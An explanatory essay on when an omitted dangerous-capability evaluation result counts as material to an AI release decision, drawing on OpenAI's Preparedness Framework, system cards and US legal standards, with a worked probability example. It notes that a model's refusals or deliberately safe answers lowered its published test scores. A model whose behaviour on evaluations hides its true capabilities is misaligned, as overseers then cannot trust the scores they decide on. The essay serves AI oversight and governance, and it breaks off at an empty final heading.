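# Which omitted safety evaluations are material to an AI release decision

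## How AI release decisions are made and how a test result can be left out

Before an AI developer releases a new model, it usually runs dangerous-capability evaluations, which test whether the model could help someone make a biological weapon, break into computer networks or do other severe harm. The developer uses the results in its release decision, which is whether to release the model, release it with limits or added safeguards, delay it, or withhold it. At release, it normally publishes a system card, a report on the testing that some companies call a model card or model report.

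An executive may approve a release without having seen one of the tests, or the system card may leave out a score that the executive saw. An omitted result is a relevant test result that a particular audience did not get, either before the release decision or in the report on it. Many omissions are harmless, such as leaving out a score that agrees with thirty-nine others. Others look like serious faults. A result is *material*, a term from law, if it is important enough to the decision that leaving it out counts as a fault. People disagree about how important a result must be to qualify, and their disagreement is hard to follow without knowing how scores lead to a decision.

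### What an evaluation measures

An evaluation gives a model a task and scores the outcome. The score is relevant to a release decision only if a chain of inference connects the task to some harm in the world. In *What Makes an Evaluation Useful?*, Gekker, Segal and colleagues (2025) recommend building that chain backwards from the decision. In their running example, the decision is whether to allow an AI system that might enable programmers without security training to attack critical infrastructure. They assume that the attackers already work at the site. Insiders know something of the network, so the ability to move from one machine to the next while still running malicious code matters far more than skill at scouting the network from outside. The last step is to set the level at which that ability becomes dangerous, such as a high probability of doing all this without being detected by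 standard security software.

Each of these links can fail. If the solution was in the model's training data, the score measures memory. If the testers cut off the internet to stop the model from looking up the answer, they remove a resource that real attackers have. Gekker and colleagues also want experts to agree on which level is dangerous while designing the test, because a dispute over that level does far more damage once the score is known.

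Some AI developers publish safety frameworks, which are policies on which capabilities they test for and what they do when those capabilities appear. A capability threshold is the level of a dangerous capability at which the framework calls for stronger safeguards or a halt. METR, a research organisation that itself tests advanced models, compared these frameworks in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). It counted twelve companies with published frameworks, nine of which set capability thresholds.

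### From score to sign-off

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers three areas: biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI systems that speed up AI research. It focuses on severe harm, which it defines as death or grave injury to thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. Each area has a "High" threshold, for a significant increase in existing dangers, and a higher "Critical" threshold, for dangers with no ready precedent. A model that reaches High needs sufficient safeguards before release, and one that reaches Critical needs them even during development.

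The company first runs a set of automated evaluations, each with an "indicative threshold" set beforehand. Staff compile the scores, and anything that affects how to interpret them, into a Capabilities Report for the Safety Advisory Group, a body of company leaders from different departments. The group is not bound by the scores and can decide that the model has crossed a capability threshold, decide that it has not, or ask for deeper work such as laboratory studies, attacks on the model by human experts, or assessment by outsiders. If the model has crossed a threshold, a second document, the Safeguards Report, lists the ways harm could occur, the protection against each, the evidence that the protection works, and the risk that remains. The group then recommends release, more testing of the safeguards, or different conditions of release.

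The group only makes a recommendation. The chief executive, or someone the chief executive names, makes the final decision and can make it without the group. A board committee can review the decision, and the board can reverse it. For major releases, OpenAI commits to publishing the scope of testing, the evaluations in each area, its reasoning, and any other context that was "decisive in the decision to deploy", though it may redact or summarise to protect safety or intellectual property.

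Kanchwala reported in August 2026, in *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*, that OpenAI was rewriting its Preparedness Framework. OpenAI was still applying the framework on 1 September, when it announced in *Path to Astra* that its Astra model met the Critical threshold for cyberattacks. By November, according to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), a model needed one safety review before it could move from research to use by employees, and another before outside users could have it. The release decision is now the last of several decisions, and a test result can be left out at any of them.

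Release procedures differ between companies. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), for example, relies on Risk Reports, with provisions for redaction and external review. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored twelve frameworks against 65 criteria drawn from risk management in fields such as aviation and nuclear power. They found that most frameworks reserve wide discretion over major steps such as a pause, and that it is unclear who holds the final decision or a veto. Where outsiders cannot tell who decides, they also cannot tell whose ignorance of a result would have mattered.

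OpenAI followed this process when it released GPT-5.3-Codex in February 2026. The *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) reports three cyber evaluations of the coding model: professional-level hacking puzzles, attacks on real flaws in web applications, and whole operations against an emulated network. Earlier models had fallen short on at least one, and the Safety Advisory Group and the company's leadership had placed them below High. GPT-5.3-Codex passed all three. OpenAI says this is necessary but not sufficient for High, because the puzzles follow scripted paths and the emulated network has no active defenders. The company said it had no definitive evidence that the model was at High, but it could not rule that out, so it treated the model as High and released it with the corresponding safeguards. On the web-application test, the new model scored 90% and its predecessor 87%, and OpenAI describes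 these results as comparable. Yet it treated only the new model as High, based on the evidence as a whole, so the size of a change in score is a poor guide to its weight in the decision.

### What the testers tried, and what they tested

A low score can mean that the model lacks the ability or that the testers did not try hard enough to bring it out, an effort called elicitation. OpenAI aims to match what a capable attacker could extract. It uses the model's strongest settings, a version that almost never refuses, and the best available scaffolds (software that lets a model use tools and carry out long tasks). If OpenAI plans to release the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, testers should also try further training, since anyone could then modify the weights. Under its framework, any single round of elicitation still gives only a lower bound on what the model can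 do. Only seven of the twelve frameworks in METR's comparison address elicitation.

The GPT-5.3-Codex card reports that an earlier model, GPT-5.2-thinking, refused or gave a deliberately safe answer 30% of the time on a multiple-choice test of hands-on laboratory knowledge, which lowered its published score. When OpenAI decides internally whether a model has crossed a threshold, it counts those responses as successes so that it doesn't mistake caution for inability. The people making the decision therefore see a higher score than the public does. The card gives the refusal rates, so a careful reader can see the gap. Without those rates, the chart would have been misleading even though every number on it was accurate.

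The meaning of a result also depends on whether the developer ran the test before or after adding safeguards. The earlier result shows what the model can do, and the later one shows how much of that ability a user can access. A model that scores high before and low after may be reasonable to release if the safeguards hold. A reader who sees only the later score cannot tell how much the model's safety depends on the safeguards, or what someone would gain by defeating them or stealing the weights. OpenAI has stopped judging safeguards by rerunning capability tests on the protected model, an approach it called flawed, and now aims to measure how well each safeguard works.

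### How a result goes missing

Sometimes a result is missing because nobody ran the test. When the developer states this openly, readers can allow for the gap. The GPT-5.3-Codex card says that OpenAI ran only 34 of the 40 web-application challenges because of technical problems with setup. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with AI risk, compared what eight companies had reported about their 2025 models and recorded several more gaps. Anthropic had run no evaluations of chemical risk for Claude Sonnet 4.5, and Google DeepMind had left two tests of AI-research ability out of its work on Gemini 2.5 Pro because of security concerns about internet access.

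In other cases the developer ran the test and did not report it. From outside, this looks the same as a test that was never run. The Future of Life Institute entered "Not Mentioned" for five of the eight companies on whether a model can automate AI research, and for three on cyberattacks. Those entries do not show whether the companies skipped the tests or ran them without reporting the results. If a developer ran no test, it has no result to disclose, and any fault lies in not testing. Withholding a result is a choice about who gets to know it. Telling the two apart takes an insider, an inspector or a later publication, so known cases probably under-represent unreported tests.

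Partial reporting is the most common kind in the published record. Meta's card for Llama 4 mentioned expert-designed evaluations of whether the model could help attackers with chemical and biological weapons but, according to the Future of Life Institute, disclosed neither their scope nor their method. The GPT-5.3-Codex card includes a "subset" of its tests for disallowed content. A report can also be complete but cover a different version from the one released, because developers often keep training a model after testing it. The Future of Life Institute therefore noted which companies had run their final round of tests on the version they released: Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI and the Chinese developer Z.ai. Relying on older results can be acceptable. Under OpenAI's framework, a model derived from one below the High threshold is ordinarily expected to need no additional safety measures, unless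 there is reason to think its abilities have grown significantly. That exception is the weak point, since the missing test may be the one that would have shown the growth.

Finally, a result may arrive after release, because laboratory studies are slow or because outsiders find better ways to elicit an ability once they have the model. Nobody withheld such a result from the release decision, although one can ask whether the developer should have waited for it. The result also bears on any later decision to keep the model available. In Astra's case, OpenAI first said that the model might reach the Critical threshold, then concluded after further evaluations that it did. If the company had released Astra between the two assessments, the confirming results would have come too late to inform the release decision.

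### Who did not see it

Inside the company, the audience is the people who recommend, make, review or can overrule the release decision. At OpenAI these are the advisory group, the chief executive, the board's committee and the board itself. Regulators see what the law requires the developer to hand over, which varies from place to place. OpenAI explains in a separate public document, the *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026), how its practices fit the emerging rules in California and the European Union. The public gets the system card. Investors read the same card to judge the company's exposure to AI-related risks, and Stelling and colleagues add to the audience the businesses that build products on a model and inherit some of its liabilities. In November 2026, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced a further audience, assessors from four outside organisations whom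 OpenAI would host on its premises under a protocol that includes rules on publication and disclosure periods.

A result can be omitted for one of these audiences and well known to another. A developer may redact a finding about pathogens from the system card because the details would help people who want to cause harm, even though its chief executive has studied them closely. In any large organisation, engineers also sometimes know the outcome of a test they ran when the chief executive does not. Only an omission inside the company deprives the decision-maker of evidence, but withholding a result from the public takes away other people's chance to object, protect themselves or decline the product.

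A test of materiality must first specify to whom the result is material. It must also specify what people knew and when, because later harm makes almost any missing warning look important. A fair judgement uses the evidence at the time of the decision, including what the developer's own staff knew and had not passed on. The test must also cover alternatives other than cancelling the release, such as adding safeguards or delaying. GPT-5.3-Codex shipped, but its cyber results still mattered because they led to safeguards that no earlier OpenAI release had needed on cyber grounds. OpenAI has held back GPT-6.1 Astra to gain time to meet its safety standards. A result that would have added a month of testing, or limited access to vetted users, would have changed the release decision even if the model had eventually come out.

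### The example release

The example release is an invented case with fixed numbers, used to apply rival tests of materiality to the same facts. A developer has a new model ready and, based on the tests it reported, estimates a 10% chance that the model poses a serious danger. The developer also ran one other test, which came back positive, and left out the result.

A test of this type comes back positive 70% of the time when the danger is real and 15% of the time when it is not. Both rates hold for models with the same record on the reported tests, so the further test adds evidence beyond those tests. The developer could have released the model as it was, released it with limits or added safeguards, delayed its release, or withheld it. The example does not specify which audience did not receive the result or how much danger the decision-maker would have accepted.

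## The view that only a result that would have changed the decision is material

The strictest view, the decisive-difference test, holds that an omitted result is material only if the release decision would have been different but for the omission. Lawyers call this "but-for" materiality. Added safeguards or a delay count as a different decision. Under this test, a score that would have alarmed everyone who read it is not material if the model would still have been released on the same day and on the same terms.

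### The case for a strict test

If an executive would have released a model on identical terms with or without the missing score, the omission did not affect who got the model, when they got it or what safeguards came with it. It is therefore hard to blame the omission for any harm that followed. The Federal Circuit, the US appeals court for patents, reasoned the same way in *Therasense, Inc. v. Becton, Dickinson and Company* (2011), when it considered patent owners who had hidden something from the patent office. The court said that an owner gains no advantage from hiding a document if the office would have granted the patent anyway.

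A strict test also discourages people from disclosing trivial information. The Federal Circuit had earlier used a looser standard, under which information was material if a reasonable examiner would probably have thought it important. Applicants protected themselves by sending the patent office everything they had. One submission contained nine hundred references, with no indication of which ones mattered. The U.S. Supreme Court's *United States v. Bagley* (1985) raises a similar concern about prosecutors, who would face "an impossible burden" if every failure to hand over helpful evidence, however trivial, counted as an error. An AI developer that sent its chief executive every evaluation score could likewise make the one that mattered hard to find.

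How far this argument applies to AI depends on the penalty. A patent owner found to have hidden something material loses the right to enforce the whole patent, and sometimes related patents too. The Federal Circuit quoted a description of this remedy as the "atomic bomb" of patent law, and gave its severity as a reason for a strict standard. An AI developer that only had to correct its system card would have much less reason to over-report. But the penalty was probably not the only cause of over-reporting in patent law, since applicants kept sending the patent office too much even after the court required stronger proof of intent to deceive.

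The strict test fits safety frameworks too, because they attach consequences to capability thresholds. If a developer sets its thresholds before testing, as Gekker and colleagues recommend, a missing score is material only if it would have put the model over a threshold. OpenAI's commitment to publish any context that was "decisive in the decision to deploy" is close to this test.

This view fits less well in practice, because bodies such as OpenAI's advisory group weigh many results together. Someone then has to reconstruct their reasoning to find out whether one more result would have changed their decision. Courts do this regularly, but they differ on how sure they need to be.

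### How sure a court must be

In *Therasense*, Abbott wanted to patent a blood-sugar test strip that worked on whole blood without a protective membrane. The patent office repeatedly rejected the application, in part because an older Abbott patent described a sensor with a membrane fitted "optionally, but preferably" for live blood. Abbott's research director then declared that a skilled reader would have understood the membrane to be necessary. A few years earlier, Abbott's lawyers had told the European Patent Office in briefs that the same words clearly made the membrane optional. Abbott never showed those briefs to the American examiner. The trial judge held the patent unenforceable. The Federal Circuit set that ruling aside and told the judge to ask whether the office would have refused the patent if it had seen the briefs.

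To decide whether a hidden document was material, the judge must apply the patent office's own rules, which allow it to refuse a claim on the balance of the evidence. A court needs stronger proof to invalidate a patent, so a document can be material even if a court would not have invalidated the patent because of it. But whoever challenges the patent must show by "clear and convincing evidence" both that the document was material and that the owner intended to deceive.

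The Federal Circuit made an exception for egregious misconduct, such as filing a plainly false affidavit. It treats such misconduct as material even if it would not have changed the patent office's decision, because people seldom go to such trouble unless they expect the lie to work. Merely staying silent does not qualify. By analogy, a doctored test score would automatically be material, but an omitted one would be material only with proof that it would have changed the decision. The exception is in tension with a 1928 Supreme Court ruling that the Federal Circuit cited in support of its general rule. In that case, an applicant had sworn that his invention was already in use to make rubber goods, when he had made only test slabs. The Supreme Court called the falsehood immaterial because the patent did not depend on it.

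Judge O'Malley, who dissented in part, would also have counted as material omissions that make a statement misleading. Four other judges dissented outright. Shifley, in *Therasense on Patent Inequitable Conduct*, quotes a dissent's charge that the majority "comes close to abolishing" the doctrine.

Criminal courts accept much less certainty. American prosecutors must give the defence any favourable evidence that is material. In *Bagley*, the two main prosecution witnesses had signed contracts to be paid by a federal agency for information. The defence had asked about such deals before the trial but learned of them only after the conviction. The U.S. Supreme Court held that evidence is material if there is a "reasonable probability" that disclosing it would have changed the outcome. Justice Blackmun's opinion defined this as a probability large enough to undermine confidence in the outcome.

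In *Kyles v. Whitley* (1995), the U.S. Supreme Court made clear that this can be less than an even chance. Curtis Kyles was on death row for a murder in a supermarket car park, convicted largely on the word of eyewitnesses. He was thin and about six feet tall. The witness the prosecution considered its best had first described the killer to police as about five feet five, with a medium build. That description fitted the informant who had led the police to Kyles. The prosecution did not disclose the statement before or during the trial. Kyles did not have to show that a jury would probably have acquitted him if it had known. The Court looked at all the undisclosed evidence together, found that it destroyed confidence in the verdict, and ordered a new trial.

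The Court did not define a reasonable probability as a number, and judges can disagree about the same evidence. In *Smith v. Cain*, the U.S. Supreme Court ordered a new murder trial because the state had not disclosed an early statement by its eyewitness that he could not identify any of the killers. One justice dissented because he saw no reasonable probability that the statement would have persuaded the jury.

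The patent judges were also trying to stop over-disclosure, whereas the U.S. Supreme Court in *Kyles* expected anxious prosecutors to disclose more than the rule required, and approved. It did so partly because guilt should be settled at trial and not in the prosecutor's private deliberations. This reasoning applies well to AI companies. An evaluation team that omits a result because it expects the chief executive to ignore it has made part of the release decision itself. Reading one more score is also a small burden compared with the harm that dangerous-capability evaluations are meant to prevent, so the criminal courts' attitude is the better model here.

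In *Therasense* and *Kyles*, the side complaining about the omission had to prove that it mattered, but in the U.S. Supreme Court's *Merck Sharp & Dohme Corp. v. Albrecht* (2019), the burden fell on the drug's maker. More than 500 people sued Merck because the label on its osteoporosis drug, Fosamax, had not warned them of an unusual kind of thigh fracture they suffered while taking it. Merck answered that the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), the US drug regulator, would have rejected such a warning, and cited the FDA's rejection of its 2008 proposal to warn of "stress fractures". But the FDA had objected that stress fractures might not be clearly related to the fractures doctors were reporting. It had invited Merck to resubmit, and Merck withdrew the application instead.

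The appeals court had wanted Merck to show it was "highly probable" that the FDA would have refused the warning. The U.S. Supreme Court declined to set any standard of proof, because it considered this a question of law for a judge. It required the company to show that it had fully informed the FDA of the reasons for the warning, and that the FDA had then told it that it would not approve one. The case was about a conflict between federal and state law, so it is only an analogy for materiality. It is still useful, because a company that never gave the regulator the full evidence could not rely on a guess about how the regulator would have reacted.

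### The example release for one decision-maker

In the example release, the developer estimated a 10% chance of serious danger based on the tests it reported, and left out a positive result from one further test. Of a thousand models with the same record on the reported tests, a hundred would be dangerous, and the further test would come back positive for 70 of them. It would also come back positive for 135 of the nine hundred safe models. Since 70 of the 205 positive results would come from dangerous models, the omitted result raises the chance of danger from 10% to about 34%.

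Whether the omitted result is material depends on the decision-maker's holding point, the probability of serious danger above which they would hold back the release. Someone with a holding point of 20% would release the model at 10% but hold it back at 34%, so the result is material for them. It is immaterial for someone with a holding point of 40%, who would release the model at either probability. Someone with a holding point below 10% would hold the model back even without the result.

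These answers assume that the only choices are to release the model as it is or to hold it back. If the person with a holding point of 40% has another option, the answer can change. Suppose serious harm is a loss of 100 and holding back is a loss of 40, which matches that holding point if holding back prevents the harm. Suppose also that a set of safeguards would add a loss of 12 and prevent four-fifths of the harm. At a 10% chance of danger, the expected loss is 10 from an ordinary release and 14 with the safeguards, so they are not worth adding. At 34%, the expected losses are 34 and about 19. This person would still release the model, but with safeguards, so the omitted result is material. The more options a developer has between releasing and withholding, the more results count as material under the decisive-difference test.

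Whether the result is material can also depend on the degree of certainty required. Suppose that, with the two original choices, investigators cannot tell what the chief executive's holding point was. They think there is a 30% chance that it was 20%, in which case the omission changed the decision, and a 70% chance that it was 40%, in which case it did not. If they must find a change more likely than not, the result is immaterial. Under the *Kyles* standard it may well be material, since a 30% chance that the company would have held the model back is arguably enough to undermine confidence in the release. If they borrowed the approach of *Merck*, the developer would have to show that the chief executive had been given the full evidence and had chosen to release anyway, which it could not do if the result was left out of what the chief executive saw.

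### Tests that nobody ran

If the developer never ran the further test, there is no result to put into this calculation. For such cases, decision theorists use the value of information, which is how much better a decision-maker can expect to do by learning something before choosing. This measure applies the decisive-difference idea before the result is known, because information has value in this sense only if some possible result would change the choice.

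Let serious harm again cost 100, and let holding back cost 20 whether or not the model is dangerous. Assume that holding prevents the harm. The holding point is then 20%, since at that probability the expected harm equals the cost of holding. Without the test, the expected loss is 10 from releasing (10% of 100) and 20 from holding, so the developer releases and expects to lose 10. With the test, the developer can wait for the result and then choose:

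| Test result | Chance of this result | Chance of danger after it | Expected loss if released | Loss if held | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 20.5% | 34.1% | 34.1 | 20 | Hold |
| Negative | 79.5% | 3.8% | 3.8 | 20 | Release |

The expected loss with the test is 0.205 × 20 + 0.795 × 3.8 = 4.1 + 3.0 = 7.1. Without it, the expected loss is 10. The test is therefore worth about 2.9 before anyone knows its result, roughly a seventh of the loss from holding back the model. The developer should run the test if the losses from running it, including those from any delay to the release, are smaller than that.

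All of this value comes from the positive result, which occurs about one time in five, when holding the model back saves about 14. If holding the model back cost 40 instead of 20, the developer would release it after either result, and the test would be worth nothing. On the decisive-difference view, that developer does nothing wrong by skipping the test. If holding the model back cost only 5, the developer would do so without the test but release the model after a negative result, so the test would be worth about 1.

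This way of judging a missing test has the advantage that it doesn't depend on luck. A developer who skips a test that is worth 2.9 and takes few resources is at fault even if the result would have been negative. The weakness is that the answer depends heavily on the developer's own starting estimate, and a slightly optimistic estimate can make a test look pointless. If the developer had put the initial chance of danger at 5% instead of 10%, a positive result would have raised it to 19.7%, just below the holding point, and the test would have been worthless.

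Lehner and Yeo (2025), in *When is using AI the rational choice?*, apply expected-utility calculations of this kind to decisions about deploying AI, mostly in radiology. They advise against relying on experts' direct estimates of the probabilities, because experts tend to be overconfident about them.

### If the decision-maker would have released anyway

Some chief executives might release a model whatever the tests showed. Their holding point is, in effect, 100%, so under the decisive-difference test no result could be material to their decision. In the example release, leaving out the positive result would count as a fault at a company whose careful chief executive has a holding point of 20%, but not at the reckless chief executive's company. The test therefore makes recklessness a defence, and the defence gets stronger the more thoroughly a company can document its recklessness. The problem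 is not purely theoretical, since some real releases have gone ahead despite warnings.

Defenders of the test can answer that the reckless chief executive is still at fault for releasing a model regardless of danger, even if the omission was immaterial. They can also point out that the chief executive is often not the only person with a say. At OpenAI the board can reverse a release decision, so a result that wouldn't have changed the chief executive's mind may still be material to the board. Both points are fair, but they don't cover a company where nobody with the power to stop a release would have used it. Under the test, staff there could leave any result out of any internal report without committing a material omission.

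It is also hard to prove whether a result would have changed the decision. After something has gone wrong, an executive who says "I would have released it anyway" is protecting the company, and nobody else can easily check the claim. Outside reviewers are likely to err in the other direction. Lehner and Yeo point out that experts looking back at an error involving AI may wrongly believe they would never have made it. They describe a malpractice suit over a missed cancer in which the plaintiff won more than $800,000, although the defence argued that a radiologist could have spotted the cancer only by knowing where to look.

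Courts have not simply taken a decision-maker's word that missing information would have made no difference. The judge who convicted Bagley without a jury later found, beyond a reasonable doubt, that knowing about the witnesses' contracts would not have changed his verdict. The U.S. Supreme Court still sent the case back for an appeals court to decide whether there was a reasonable probability of a different outcome. Putting the burden of proof on the developer, as in *Merck*, would also stop most of these claims, because a developer that hid a result from its chief executive could hardly prove what the chief executive would have done with it. It would not stop the worst of them, because a company with a long record of reading alarming results and releasing anyway might well meet the burden.

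The usual solution is to ask whether a reasonable person in the chief executive's position would have decided differently had they seen the missing result. Courts already do something similar. In *Therasense*, the Federal Circuit told the trial judge to ask what the patent office would have done under its own rules, rather than what the individual examiner would have done. In *Kyles*, the U.S. Supreme Court considered how competent defence lawyers would have used the evidence.

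Asking what a reasonable decision-maker would have done removes the recklessness defence, but it gives up much of what made the strict test attractive. The first argument for the strict test was that it tied fault to consequences. If the real decision-maker was unreasonable, an omission can now be material, and the developer at fault for it, even though the decision-maker would have released the model on the same terms anyway.

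The reply also makes the answer less definite. A real chief executive has one holding point, even if it is hard to find out, but reasonable people have a range of them. In the example release, a reasonable person with a holding point of 20% would have held the model back, while one with a holding point of 40% would have released it. The only part of the strict view that remains is the requirement that the result would have changed the reasonable person's decision, not just that they would have wanted to see it.

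## The view that a result is material if a reasonable decision-maker would have weighed it

Under the reasonable-decision-maker test, a missing result is material if a reasonable person in the decision-maker's position would probably have considered it important. It need not have changed anyone's decision. The test comes from American securities law, which protects people who vote on or trade a company's shares.

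### What shareholders should know before they vote

The standard wording dates from the U.S. Supreme Court's decision in *TSC Industries, Inc. v. Northway, Inc.* (1976). National Industries had bought 34% of TSC, and five of TSC's ten directors were National's nominees. TSC's board then proposed selling the company to National, and TSC's shareholders would receive National shares and warrants (rights to buy shares at a fixed price). The two companies sent shareholders a proxy statement, the document that asks for their votes, and the sale went through.

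Northway, a TSC shareholder, sued over omissions from the proxy statement. The statement did not disclose that National's president chaired TSC's board. It also reported that an investment bank considered the terms fair, but omitted a later letter in which the bank valued the warrants at about $3.50 each, when they were trading at $5.25. Owners of TSC's common shares appeared to gain 22% from the deal at the market price, but only 2% at the bank's price.

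An appeals court ruled for Northway because it treated as material any fact that a reasonable shareholder "might" consider important. The U.S. Supreme Court thought this standard was too low and required a "substantial likelihood" that a reasonable shareholder would consider the missing fact important when deciding how to vote. Northway had to show that the fact would have had real significance in the shareholder's deliberations, but not that it would have changed their vote. In other words, the fact would have had to significantly alter the "total mix" of information available.

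Even so, the Court overturned the ruling for Northway, and much of its reasoning relied on the total mix of information. Shareholders already knew about National's 34% stake and its five directors, so learning who chaired the board would have mattered less to them. The bank's letter also seemed to contain nothing new, because one of the bank's partners, who sat on TSC's board, had already told the other directors that the warrants might fall in price but that he still thought the offer fair. At the share prices of early October 1969, when the companies agreed to the exchange, TSC's common shareholders gained 14% even with the warrants at $3.50. The Court left for trial whether the proxy statement had led shareholders to expect more than that, and whether the difference was material.

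The Court added that if the 34% stake and the five directors had been left out, it could have found the omission materially misleading without a trial, even if National did not control TSC. Shareholders would want to know about strong signs of control whether or not control existed. By the same reasoning, a test result that points to danger can be material to an AI release even if the model later turns out to be harmless.

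The Court conceded that judges would ideally determine whether shareholders would have approved the sale with full information. Because nobody can know that with certainty, and because management controls what goes into a proxy statement, the Court resolved doubts about an omission's importance in favour of the shareholders. AI developers similarly control what goes into their system cards, and evaluation teams often control what reaches the chief executive.

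### Unlikely events and inconclusive evidence

Shareholders voting on a sale know what is on offer, but a release decision depends on harms that may never happen. The U.S. Supreme Court's *Basic, Inc. v. Levinson* (1988) is a closer comparison because it concerned merger talks that might have come to nothing. Basic, a manufacturer of heat-resistant materials, publicly denied three times in 1977 and 1978 that it was in merger talks. In December 1978 its board accepted an offer of $46 a share from Combustion Engineering, whose representatives had been meeting Basic's officers since 1976. Investors who had sold their shares after the first denial sued, claiming that the denials had kept the price too low.

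The Court judged the materiality of merger talks by a rule from an earlier appeals case, which balances the probability of an event against its magnitude. It rejected Basic's argument that, because talks often collapse before the companies agree on price and structure, they are immaterial until then. A takeover ends a small company's independent existence, so talks about one can be material at an early stage even though most such talks probably fail. Evidence of probability might include board resolutions or instructions to bankers. The Court gave no formula for balancing probability and magnitude, but the simplest is to multiply them, as in an expected loss.

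The Court also rejected the worry that news of uncertain talks would mislead investors. It quoted an appeals court's remark that this assumes investors are "nitwits" who cannot understand that mergers are risky. Basic's need for secrecy was also irrelevant to materiality, because it affects whether a company must disclose information, not whether the information is important. A test result about pathogens would therefore still be material even if an AI developer had good reason to keep it out of its system card.

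The evidence itself was weak in *Matrixx Initiatives, Inc. v. Siracusano*, which the U.S. Supreme Court decided in 2011. Matrixx sold Zicam, a nasal cold remedy that brought in 70% of the company's sales. Shareholders alleged that Matrixx had promoted Zicam's safety without disclosing reports from doctors and researchers that some users had lost their sense of smell. The share price fell 23.8% on the day the reports became public, according to the US government's brief in the case, *Matrixx Initiatives Inc. v. Siracusano*, from the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US stock-market regulator. According to the National Law Review's *Supreme Court Determines Materiality Standard Adverse Event Reports*, the trial court had dismissed the suit because the reports were not statistically significant, meaning there were too few to rule out coincidence by the usual standard.

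The Supreme Court let the suit go ahead. As HBW Insight (2011) reported, Justice Sotomayor noted that the FDA sometimes acts on evidence that suggests, but does not prove, that a drug causes harm. It requires makers of over-the-counter drugs to add a warning once there is reasonable evidence of an association with a serious hazard. If the regulator and medical experts act on such evidence, a reasonable investor may too. *Manufacturer Can Be Sued for Failing to Disclose Adverse Reports*, by the law firm Morgan Lewis, describes the limits the Court set. Statistical significance remains relevant, and drug makers need not disclose every report of a side effect. A few reports with no sign that the drug was the cause would not have been enough. The investors met the requirement for "something more" by alleging that Matrixx had information plausibly linking Zicam to the loss of smell.

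### The case for using the test on AI releases

The argument for applying this standard to AI starts with the size of the possible harms. Suppose a developer estimates a 0.1% chance that its model will cause $200 billion of damage, enough to count as severe harm in OpenAI's framework. A positive result from an evaluation as reliable as the one in the example release would raise that chance to about 0.47%. An executive could still truthfully call the model more than 99% safe, but the expected damage would have risen from $200 million to about $930 million. Under the rule in *Basic*, the result is clearly important.

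Capability tests can also be small, and chance has a large effect on small samples. OpenAI ran 34 web-application challenges on GPT-5.3-Codex. If each counted once, a model with a true success rate of 90% would typically score about five percentage points above or below that by chance. The model's score differed from its predecessor's by only three points. A developer that reported only statistically significant changes could miss a real increase in ability for several releases in a row. It could also choose tests too small to produce a significant result. *Matrixx* is a good precedent for rejecting a lack of statistical significance as an excuse for omitting a result.

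A single result also rarely decides a release. If a body such as OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group would have made the same recommendation with any one result missing, no individual result is material under the decisive-difference test, even though the group could hardly have done its work with all of them missing. The standard in *TSC* fits this kind of deliberation much better because it allows several facts to be important to the same decision.

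Securities law treats fault and harm separately, which answers the strongest argument for the decisive-difference test, that an omission which changed nothing cannot be blamed for later harm. In *Basic*, the U.S. Supreme Court said that the company could defeat an investor's claim by showing that the investor would have sold for unrelated reasons, such as political pressure, even if its denial of the talks was material. Likewise, an AI developer could be at fault for hiding a result without being responsible for harm that would have happened anyway. The recklessness defence fails for the same reason. A chief executive who ignores every warning might break the link between the omission and the harm, but a reasonable person would still have considered the result important.

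### Applying the test to the example release

Suppose a reasonable decision-maker in the example release has a holding point of 40% and can only release the model or hold it back. The omitted result raises the estimated danger from 10% to about 34%, so this person would release the model with or without it. The omission is still material under the reasonable-decision-maker test, because the result brings this person much closer to holding the model back.

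At 10%, they would need a further piece of evidence six times as likely to come from a dangerous model as from a safe one to reach their holding point. At 34%, evidence only 1.3 times as likely would be enough. Even if they released the model on the same day and terms, they would know that one modest warning from early users should make them withdraw it, whereas without the omitted result they would probably dismiss that warning.

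The result is not statistically significant, because safe models test positive 15% of the time and the usual standard allows a false alarm rate of at most 5%. A developer that used significance as the cut-off could leave the result out, even though it more than triples the estimated danger.

Now suppose the developer left out two positive results from tests of this kind, and the two tests' errors are independent. With either result alone, the chance of danger is 34%, and this decision-maker releases the model. With both, it is about 71%, and the decision-maker holds the model back. If investigators examine the omissions separately, neither is material under the decisive-difference test. They can avoid this by considering all the missing evidence together, as the Supreme Court did in *Kyles*, but only if they know about all of it. Under the reasonable-decision-maker test, each omission would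 be material even if the other never came to light.

In the example, the further test adds evidence beyond the reported tests. If it had nearly duplicated one of them, the estimate would have stayed close to 10%, and omitting it would have been like leaving out who chaired TSC's board. The total mix also differs between audiences. A chief executive who has seen forty other scores that support the same conclusion would learn little from the result, but members of the public who have seen only three may learn a lot from it.

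### Disagreement about what is reasonable

One objection is that nobody has settled what "reasonable" means for an AI developer. Shareholders mostly want the same thing from their shares, so a court can ask which facts bear on the value of the company. AI developers, by contrast, do not agree on which capabilities are too dangerous to release. Of the twelve companies whose safety frameworks METR compared, three set no capability thresholds.

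The test does not require decision-makers to agree on when to hold a release. In the example release, someone with a holding point of 20% and someone with a holding point of 40% would make different decisions at 34%, but both would want to see the result. Disagreement about holding points therefore matters far less here than under the decisive-difference test, where it can determine whether a result is material.

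Disagreements over what an evaluation shows are harder to resolve. One developer may regard a high score on a set of hacking puzzles as a serious warning sign, while another thinks the puzzles have little to do with real attacks. They would disagree about how much the score should raise the estimate, and so about whether leaving it out matters. The standard also sets no threshold for how large a change must be to count as material. Few people would complain if a developer left out a result that moved the estimate from 10% to 11%, but people would probably argue about one that moved it to 15%.

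Securities law has this problem too. In *TSC*, the U.S. Supreme Court said that materiality calls for "delicate assessments" of what a reasonable shareholder would infer from the facts, so it usually left them to a trial. *The Two Faces of Materiality* (2013) traces two definitions of materiality to *Basic* alone. And a company cannot tell in advance from the phrase "something more" in *Matrixx* how much more is enough.

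The uncertainty is a good reason for mild penalties in close cases but a weaker reason to reject the materiality test, because a developer's own commitments often supply the missing standard. If a company's safety framework treats a certain evaluation as evidence of danger, the company cannot easily argue later that a reasonable person would have ignored the result.

### A proposal for disclosure to investors

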